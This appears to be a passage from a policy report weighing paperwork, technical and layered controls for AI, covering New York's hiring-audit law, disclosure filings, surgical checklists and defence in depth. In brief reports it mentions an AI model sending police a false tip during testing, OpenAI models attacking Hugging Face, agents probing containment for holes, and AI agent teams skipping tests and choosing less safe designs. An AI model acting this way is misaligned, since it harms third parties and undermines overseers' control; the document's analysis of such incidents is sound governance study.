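The third step doesn't follow from the first two. A company that could comply on paper alone may still do more, and one that commissions an audit only to satisfy a rule may fix the system if the audit finds problems. Establishing the third step requires measuring harm with and without the rule, which happens much less often than counting documents.

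### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or assess staff for promotion. Each year, they must have an independent auditor test the tool for differences by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of each audit and notify candidates that they use the tool.

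The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%). The impact ratio for women is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish it, keep using the tool and still comply with this law, though other discrimination law applies. The first two steps of the critics' argument are therefore true of the law as written. The city was relying on publicity to reduce bias, expecting that candidates could avoid biased tools and employers would want better ones.

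That plan depended on candidates being able to find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the research team found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), including 11 employers that had published both.

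It would be wrong to conclude that the other 95% broke the law. It applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than anything else. Two companies can use identical software, and only one of them may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself which side of the line it is on, and outsiders can't check. The researchers call the result "null compliance": they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. (Mumtaz and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for signs of compliance in news reports of 480 incidents.)

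Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some were surely right. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law did cover and then declined to publish the results. This may have made financial sense, because fines run to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, while a published audit with poor ratios could help somebody bring a discrimination case that costs much more.

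New York's experience only partly fits the complaint about paperwork. The law produced surprisingly little paperwork, because the easiest response was often to decide that the law didn't apply.

### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. More than half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers did publish some unflattering results.

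The data behind the ratios were often poor. The law lets auditors use "test data" when a tool has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit did not measure how the tool treats real people. Auditors who used real applicants' data could pool it from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit that contained few or none of its own decisions.

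Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor had left them out of the ratios. A modest number of such applicants can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.84, and another 20 applicants do not state their group. If all 20 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would fall to 35% (42 of 120) and the ratio to 0.70. If the tool selected all 20, the second group's rate would be about 52%, slightly higher than the first group's 50%.

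Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. They found that up to 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants came from one group, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools discriminated, but a reported ratio of 0.84 doesn't rule out discrimination when many applicants are missing from the audit.

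The law's formula has a further weakness when a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Auditors then compare the share of each group that scores above the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, point out that two groups can be equal at the median and very unequal elsewhere. For example, both groups could average 50 points, with group A's scores clustered around 50 (a standard deviation of 5) and group B's spread out (a standard deviation of 15).

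| Score needed to advance | Group A advancing | Group B advancing | Impact ratio for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, the median | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 55 | 15.9% | 36.9% | 0.43 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 0.09 |

The audit would report a perfect 1.00. But if the groups were equally large, an employer that interviewed only people scoring 60 or more would meet about 11 candidates from group B for every one from group A.

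Real scores are rarely this lopsided, but Filippi and colleagues found milder cases in data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. For each of ten models the company had trained, they compared the median test with the company's actual cut-off, once for sex and once for ethnicity. In three of the 20 comparisons, the actual cut-off violated the four-fifths rule for some group and the median test missed it. The researchers work for Holistic AI, which sells audits under this law and would presumably gain if they were stricter, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

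Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), from another firm that sells audits, note in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the law does not say what source or period an auditor's data must come from, and that auditors depend on what the audited company gives them. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but the smallest groups, such as Native Americans, often get no result.

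### How the city enforced the law

A regulator that read the audits closely could have caught many of these faults. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

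The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a perfect hotline would have received few complaints, because candidates seldom know that software has assessed them.

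The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had published the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

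In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak, since the law makes such evidence almost impossible to get. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations. But it declined to look for violations beyond complaints, to study why it received so few, or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, produces many of the audits, so it has an interest in employers taking the law seriously.)

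Some employers did change their practices. One told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. This is evidence that the second step doesn't hold for every employer. Whether avoiding the tools made hiring fairer is unknown, because the recruiters who took over may also be biased and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

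*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect. New York's experience therefore supports the first two steps of the critics' argument and leaves the third untested.

### Filings for investors and policies for staff

Other documents about AI risk are far more common than bias audits. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe their main risks to investors. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* examined annual reports from 2019 to 2024 and counted any mention of an AI-related term as a disclosure, so a company's disclosures can increase every year without the company reporting anything that has happened.

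Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether actual incidents appear in these filings. They matched 307 entries in the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 US-listed companies, then searched three standard types of filing from the 12 months after each incident.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
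| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely connected to what had happened. It covered both the type of technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194. For example, a company whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice could fall into the second group by warning only that generative AI is a new technology.

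The searches seem to have been thorough. For 40 incidents with no specific disclosure, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing in full and found no disclosure they had missed. But they did not check press releases or company websites, where some of the incidents may well appear.

As Chincholikar and Chawla stress, the study doesn't show that companies broke any rule. Under securities law, disclosure depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider an event important, and no US rule required companies to report AI incidents as such. Alphabet alone accounts for 86 of the 307 incidents, and few of those would noticeably affect its profits. Most disclosures followed large losses or formal legal action. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors one of about $478 million related to Cruise, its self-driving car unit. Because these filings are meant to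 protect investors, they leave out almost everything about how AI systems fail. Learning about those failures would take a different kind of document, so the gaps in these filings don't show that documents are useless.

Companies also write AI policies for their own staff, but the people responsible often doubt that these work well. The AAA-ICDR Institute's *The AI Governance Gap* (May 2026) reports on a survey of 500 senior lawyers, technology leaders and executives at organisations with revenues of at least $100 million. Of these organisations, 87% had formal AI principles or policies, but only 22% of respondents said these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice.

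These are opinions, and nobody checked them against incidents. A respondent who answers "inconsistent execution" might have seen a serious failure or just a late form. The survey's more concrete questions are more useful. Only 33% of organisations had a clear process for escalating a problem when an AI system misbehaved, while 42% handled such problems informally, case by case. Organisations need an escalation process to respond to these problems, and a written policy doesn't replace one. Only 28% systematically used what they had learned to update their rules.

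In the survey, 63% of organisations that used AI extensively had a clear escalation process, compared with 3% of those that used it little. Organisations may learn from using AI that they need such a process, or well-run organisations may adopt AI sooner. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and neither would show that an escalation process reduces harm.

### Court certificates and invented citations

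Courts seem to offer a direct test of the third step, because they have both a paperwork requirement and a visible harm. After lawyers began filing briefs that cited cases invented by chatbots, some judges imposed certification rules as well as fines. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr, a federal district judge in northern Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked whatever the AI wrote. Other judges adopted their own rules, while many courts relied on lawyers' existing duty to verify what they file.

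Invented citations continued to appear in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained only a handful of cases from 2023, but more than 500 in total by November 2025.

A rise in the number of filings with invented cases doesn't prove that the rules failed. Suppose lawyers use AI to draft 1,000 filings in one year, and 2% contain an invented case, which makes 20 bad filings. The next year they use it for 20,000 filings, and a certification rule cuts the rate to 0.5%, which makes 100. The count has risen fivefold, even though the rule has prevented three-quarters of the 400 bad filings expected at the old rate.

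Judges and opposing lawyers also now know to look for invented cases, so they probably find a larger share of them. The database covers courts worldwide, including many that never adopted a certification rule. Many of its cases involve people who represented themselves and may never have heard of such a rule.

A better test would compare, before and after the change, courts that adopted a rule with similar courts that did not. Researchers could check the citations in a random sample of filings from each court, so that the result wouldn't depend on who noticed an error. Until someone does this, the rising count is poor evidence for either side.

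A certificate alone will probably still do little, because a lawyer can sign it without checking the citations. It may remind careless lawyers to check, and it makes a false statement easier to punish. But court software that looked up every citation at filing would catch an invented case regardless of what the lawyer had signed.

### One surgical checklist, two results

Researchers have tested paper-based controls more carefully in medicine, and the best-known result strongly favours them. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams began using a 19-item checklist, which included confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges before closing. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications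 from 11% to 7%.

Ontario then encouraged its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist and required them to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%. The odds of death, adjusted for differences between patients, were 0.91 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). That range is compatible with a useful reduction or with none, but not with the near halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

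Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the likely reason was that surgical teams had not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in almost every operation, but these were self-reports, and a nurse can tick all 19 boxes after the surgeon has started.

In the eight hospitals, researchers trained local teams and introduced the list gradually, while observers recorded what staff did in the operating theatre. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34% to 57%. This change in practice makes it more believable that the checklist saved lives, but it also suggests that the list was only one part of what the hospitals introduced.

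Other explanations for the difference give the checklist less credit. The 2009 study had no comparison group, so something else may have improved during the same months, and staff tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching. Ontario's death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals, so it had less room to fall. The two studies therefore can't show how much a checklist helps when teams use it properly. Ontario's results do show that a health system can report almost universal compliance without a detectable fall in deaths, which is close to what critics of checklist governance would predict.

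### Inspectors who visit, and security that hospitals use

The clearest evidence that a procedural control can reduce harm comes from workplace inspections. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

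Because the workplaces were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence than either checklist study. The reduction was moderate, but it came from a single kind of visit, and the researchers found no sign that the companies lost jobs or sales.

An inspector who walks through a workshop can see whether the saws have guards and order the company to fit any that are missing, whereas a regulator who reads the company's written statement learns only what the company claims.

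Research on hospital data breaches is closer to the problem of AI governance, because it concerns technology that an organisation can buy and then neglect. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 breaches. They distinguished *symbolic* adoption, where a hospital acquires security measures largely to look responsible, from *substantive* adoption, where it builds them into daily work. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It helped more in hospitals classed as substantive adopters, though even there the benefit took time.

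However, the researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from a statistical model, without observing staff at work. The model used characteristics such as size, age and whether the hospital was for-profit or academic. Smaller hospitals may also have had fewer security specialists, which would weaken their defences even if their adoption was sincere. Still, the study suggests that technical safeguards can be for show just as documents can, for example when a company buys a filter, mentions it in a report and never looks at what it flags.

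Several differences help explain why some of these controls worked and others apparently did not. The items on the surgical checklist are precautions, so a team that completes them honestly has already made the operation safer, whereas a bias audit only measures a problem that somebody still has to decide to fix. California's inspectors could demand repairs, much like pre-release reviewers who can block a launch, but New York's law only required a number and attached no consequence to it. In both California and the eight hospitals, someone other than the person filling in the form observed what people did.

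New York's regulator has agreed to use demonstrations of hiring software in its investigations. If it chose employers for these demonstrations at random, researchers could later compare how the inspected and uninspected employers' tools treated different groups, and so learn whether observation reduces harm.

### Does false assurance make things worse?

The fourth step of the argument is the most serious because it implies that a weak rule can be worse than none. Ben Green makes a related objection that ineffective human oversight gives agencies a false sense of security. Documents increase harm in this way only if somebody believes them and therefore takes a risk or drops a precaution.

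Good evidence shows that some documents are misleading. Gerchick and colleagues describe a New York audit that used only test data and showed every result in green on a dashboard. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, although the published version did not say how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

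People whom these documents misled into doing harm are much harder to find. Job seekers are unlikely to have been misled, since trained students given half an hour could rarely find the audits. Employers are more likely to have been. A personnel manager choosing software may see the green dashboard in a sales presentation and decide that no further testing is necessary. This is the harm the critics have in mind, but no study has yet measured how often it happens.

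In March 2026, an anonymous Substack post accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain security and privacy certifications, of misleading customers into believing that they complied with the rules. The post alleged that Delve had given customers ready-made evidence of meetings and tests that never took place, and had steered them to auditors who approved reports with little scrutiny.

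Delve denied this and called the post misleading. It said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue compliance reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also said that the material the post called ready-made evidence was a set of templates to help customers document their processes, and that other compliance companies offer similar ones.

The two accounts differ partly over what a template is for. A template for the minutes of a security meeting saves time if the company holds the meeting and fills in what people decided, but it becomes false evidence if the company skips the meeting and files it anyway. An auditor who reads only the minutes can't tell whether the meeting took place. The allegations are anonymous, and even if accurate, they show false assurance rather than harm. To establish the fourth step, someone would have to identify a customer that left out a safeguard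 because it believed it was already compliant, and a breach the safeguard would have stopped.

The hospital research comes closest to showing harm, because it linked symbolic adoption to more breaches. But it compared symbolic adopters with substantive ones, not with hospitals that had adopted nothing, so symbolic adoption may still be better than none. In Ontario, where Leape suspected that compliance was often only on paper, deaths did not rise. False assurance could in theory increase harm, and is more likely where buyers rely on a certificate instead of their own tests, but there is little evidence that it has done so overall.

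### What documents are good for

Supporters of documentation requirements can accept most of this criticism and still want the rules. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that enforcing rules on AI requires some way to test whether systems comply. They compare AI audits to US car regulation, in which regulators check safety and emissions and verify manufacturers' fuel economy claims. They see bad audits as a reason to give auditors better access.

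Cen and Alur want auditors, at a minimum, to be able to choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. An auditor of hiring software could then submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and would depend much less on data picked by the employer. Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a statistical test. The law would set a starting presumption, for example that a tool does not discriminate, and specify how strong the evidence must be to overturn it. Lawmakers would then have to define what counts as failing, which New York's law did not do.

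Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest a cheaper addition. Regulators would pick a small share of audited systems at random and re-examine them in depth, running each system together with its developers and auditors. A company that had supplied misleading data could not be sure of escaping detection. A similar proposal in The Regulatory Review, for "proof drills", would require an organisation to produce an examinable record of a single outcome on demand. A hospital might have to show how its software reached one patient's result on a particular day, which is difficult to prepare for with a template.

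Even poor documents have some value because someone else can check them. In New York, the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations by reviewing companies that had published audits, but they could learn much less about employers that had decided the law didn't apply. Similarly, the FTC could describe in its complaint what Rite Aid had overlooked partly because an internal presentation listed the only risk the company had considered.

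Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends incident reports as a shared factual record. Evaluators can use them to design tests, insurers to estimate which controls reduce risk, and courts to distinguish a failure that a company should have foreseen from a new one. But Hoefer also recognises the liability problem that McGregor described, since a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

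Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Outsiders know about the incident because Anthropic disclosed it. The reported dates show that the company's monitoring missed the tip for about two months, a weakness that no policy document would have shown.

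Reports can also prompt other companies to look for the same fault. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, AI developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A company has to notice a weakness before it can repair it, though finding an incident doesn't by itself prevent another.

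In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, investigate root causes and report near misses as well as incidents. They also ask developers to strengthen their controls before a system resumes operation. This last request addresses paper compliance, because a developer that writes an excellent report but leaves its controls unchanged has not followed the guidance.

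Voluntary guidance relies on developers to judge their own repairs, and binding rules currently require less than that guidance does. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a report.

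## Arguments for putting one kind of control first

A developer with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend it first on reviews and investigations or on software that blocks harmful actions. Some safety specialists favour the software, because people forget things, get tired and get distracted. Others would start with how the organisation is run, because its managers decide what software to install. A common compromise is to use several controls at once, so that one catches what another misses. These arguments all come from older industries, and not all of them apply well to AI.

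### Technical safeguards first

The case for technical safeguards usually starts from the hierarchy of controls, a ranking that workplace safety specialists use to choose precautions. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency, lists five levels, with the preferred ones first:

1. elimination, such as changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical;
2. substitution, such as replacing solvent-based inks with plant-based ones;
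3. engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation;
4. administrative controls, such as training and job rotation;
5. personal protective equipment, such as hard hats and respirators.

The top three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction". Engineering controls correspond closely to technical safeguards, and administrative controls to procedural ones. The argument is that people don't follow rules reliably, so an organisation should install controls that don't depend on people wherever it can and use rules for whatever danger remains.

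There is good evidence for the ranking in ordinary workplaces. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when nobody at the workplace had to decide whether to use them. Safety training alone achieved little. Laws and enforcement had smaller effects, but these can prevent many injuries when a law covers millions of workers. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the search ended in 2015, so the review doesn't cover today's AI.

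In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) apply a similar ranking to the most capable AI systems. The ranking comes from an international safety guide that prefers inherently safe design to guards, and guards to information for users. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data resembles safe design, while a filter around the finished model is a guard. But they question whether developers can rely on this order. Early evidence suggests that removing data can prevent a model from learning a complex scientific subject but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

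The hierarchy is a better argument for hard limits than for filters. A filter works when nobody is watching, but it can wrongly block or allow a request, whereas a guard over a saw blade keeps out every hand. According to CDC, the best engineering controls prevent users from interfering with them and don't make the work harder. A hard limit, such as a password that doesn't give permission to delete data, meets both criteria fairly well. A filter that blocks a vaccine researcher makes the work harder, and attackers keep looking for ways around filters.

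Even hard limits may weaken as AI improves, because AI agents, unlike saws, can look for gaps in their guards. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, called it a "losing battle" to focus solely on securing test environments. She argued in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that agents with the same motivations would be far more capable in six months and would keep looking for holes. She objects mainly to relying on barriers, and wants common standards for developers and models that are no longer motivated to cheat. The standards would be procedural, but a model with no tendency to cheat would be closer to elimination, the top of the hierarchy.

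Unfair decisions are a harder problem for this argument, because an engineer can block an action only by describing it precisely enough for software to recognise. That can be done for deleting a database, but "treat patients unfairly" is too vague. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using healthcare costs as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure hid it. The program could have passed an automatic check that tested only how well it predicted costs. Software can enforce a minimum standard of fairness between groups, but first somebody has to choose the measure, the groups and the minimum.

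Some researchers doubt the ranking even for physical harm. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 controls that clinical teams at four British hospitals had planned. Thirty-five were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. Liberati and colleagues argue that a control's fit with the hazard matters more than its rank, so they don't conclude that the teams chose badly. Training, for example, may be the better choice if staff don't know a procedure. This argument is sensible, but the study didn't measure whether any of the 42 controls reduced harm, and the teams may have preferred rules because they are cheap. The surgical checklist, an administrative control, is somewhat better evidence for the researchers' view, despite the weaker results in Ontario.

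### Procedure first

The opposing argument is that every technical safeguard depends on people deciding to pay for it, install it and leave it switched on. An organisation that makes these decisions badly will lack safeguards or let them decay, so improving its decisions should protect against more dangers than any single safeguard could.

Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the plant's owners had stopped refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff, as MIT engineer Nancy Leveson recounts in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). The immediate trigger was somebody leaving out a metal disk while washing pipes. Leveson argues that the plant was in such a poor state that something else would have set off an accident even if the disk had been in place.

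Kroll and colleagues make a similar case about AI. They value technical work but object when companies leave safety to filters or treat a good test score as proof of safety. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates could hurt it badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. The staff had already found the danger, so a better test would not have helped.

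One objection is that this reasoning can classify every failure as procedural. If a missing brake counts as a management failure because managers could have fitted one, no accident will count as technical. The claim that procedure matters most would then be true by definition and would not help anyone choose a repair.

An air crash that Leveson discusses shows how easily this can happen. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, intended to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The chart identified it as "R", but in the flight computer "R" meant a different beacon, near Bogotá. When a pilot typed "R", the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations, including a skipped check, poor training, a computer that gave no warning and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains the sequence of events. In her view, the "root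 cause" depends on where investigators decide to stop, and those who want to assign blame often stop at the first suitable person.

Leveson proposes treating an accident as a failure of control across the whole organisation. Investigators identify the safety rule that the system broke, then ask at every level, from the equipment to the regulator, who or what should have enforced it and why that didn't work. This analysis of the whole organisation can produce a hard limit for the software. In one of her examples, a computer runs a chemical reactor in which cooling water has to flow whenever the catalyst does, so the programmers are given an exact requirement to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

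Leveson's approach is also more informative than a general complaint about procedure. When OpenAI resumed testing before the attack on Hugging Face, its security leaders had not heard about the message board that on-call staff had found. Investigators asking Leveson's questions would find that gap and a specific way to close it: whoever approves a restart should first see what earlier responders found. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies her method to the ways people could lose control of AI systems.

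Leveson's work only partly supports putting procedures first. She cites research that found that management's commitment to safety was the most important factor in accidents. But in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the most effective remedies eliminate hazards or make them much less likely, such as by using safer materials or simpler designs. Both claims can be true because bad management can cause an accident even when the best remedy is a change to the equipment.

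Good management is also hard to create deliberately. Kroll and colleagues warn that a company can't install a safety culture like an operating system. Appointing an official critic does little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality or if the critic can't influence decisions. A company can restrict what an agent may delete much faster than it can change how its managers respond to bad news.

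### Combining layers

Supporters of *defence in depth* accept that every control misses something, so they use several. Harm then occurs only if all of them fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI have endorsed the approach.

How much a second control helps depends on whether it misses the same events as the first. Suppose a filter and a human reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous events. If their misses are independent, the reviewer misses a tenth of what gets past the filter, and together they miss 1%.

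If half of each control's misses have a shared cause, such as a mistaken description of the danger that both rely on, then 50 out of 1,000 dangerous events get past both controls for this reason. Each control also misses 50 of the other 950 events, and these misses overlap by chance in about 2.6 cases (50 × 50 / 950). In total, about 53 events, or 5.3%, get past both controls.

| Controls, each missing 10% | Events missed by all, per 1,000 |
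|---|---|
| One | 100 |
| Two, with half of each one's misses sharing a cause | 53 |
| Three, with the same shared cause | 50 |
| Two, independent | 10 |
| Three, independent | 1 |

A third control with the same weakness would catch only about three more events. Repairing the shared weakness would reduce the number of events the original two miss from 53 to about three, so it is better to look for a shared cause before adding another control.

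Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten controls each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. In a theoretical analysis, not a measurement, they considered which of seven general kinds of failure could affect each of seven techniques for making AI models safe, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. They also point out that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances.

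Pairing a procedural control with a technical one doesn't guarantee that the two are independent. Leveson quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that normal pressure to produce more at lower cost creates the conditions for accidents. A single budget cut could remove both the engineers who maintain a filter and the reviewers who check what it flags.

Extra safeguards can also cause accidents, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*. Each safeguard makes a system more complicated, so the parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts also depend closely on one another, trouble can spread before anyone understands it. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Leveson describes flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that had two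 versions of its control software in case one was faulty. Every software problem in the tests came from the system that managed the two versions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI deployment has to show which interactions matter. This can be done for the false gun alert in Baltimore County. The school system sent alerts to additional staff to keep them informed, and one of those staff members set off a police response after reviewers had cancelled the alert.

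Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly connected, and that society should not build the most dangerous ones. Dulac and colleagues reply that he considered only one way to make a system safer, adding redundant parts. Engineers can also simplify a system or separate its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. This is a good argument for hard limits, since an agent with fewer permissions can affect fewer things. It gives less support to a company that wants to add a second filter and a third reviewer, because those add redundancy.

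### An experiment with teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra checking makes a group safer, using AI agents in place of staff. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

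In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose between safety and cost.

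Teams mostly chose less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in one kind of team, therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in another kind of team.

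The researchers then tried several changes to the team. This table gives the average gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
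| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

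Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. They accounted for only 6% of the benefit of the safety specification, which probably just made the agents more cautious. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so the evidence that the changes worked is stronger than the evidence for why they worked.

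Greater caution isn't always an improvement. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but at four times the target cost. The safety lead alone also made little difference in the news task, and for one model even the combination closed only part of the gap. All the models came from one company. Still, the experiment is good evidence against assuming that more reviewers make a system safer. It is also consistent with Kroll and colleagues' report that human organisations with strong safety records share safety duties widely but make clear who decides.

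### When each kind should come first

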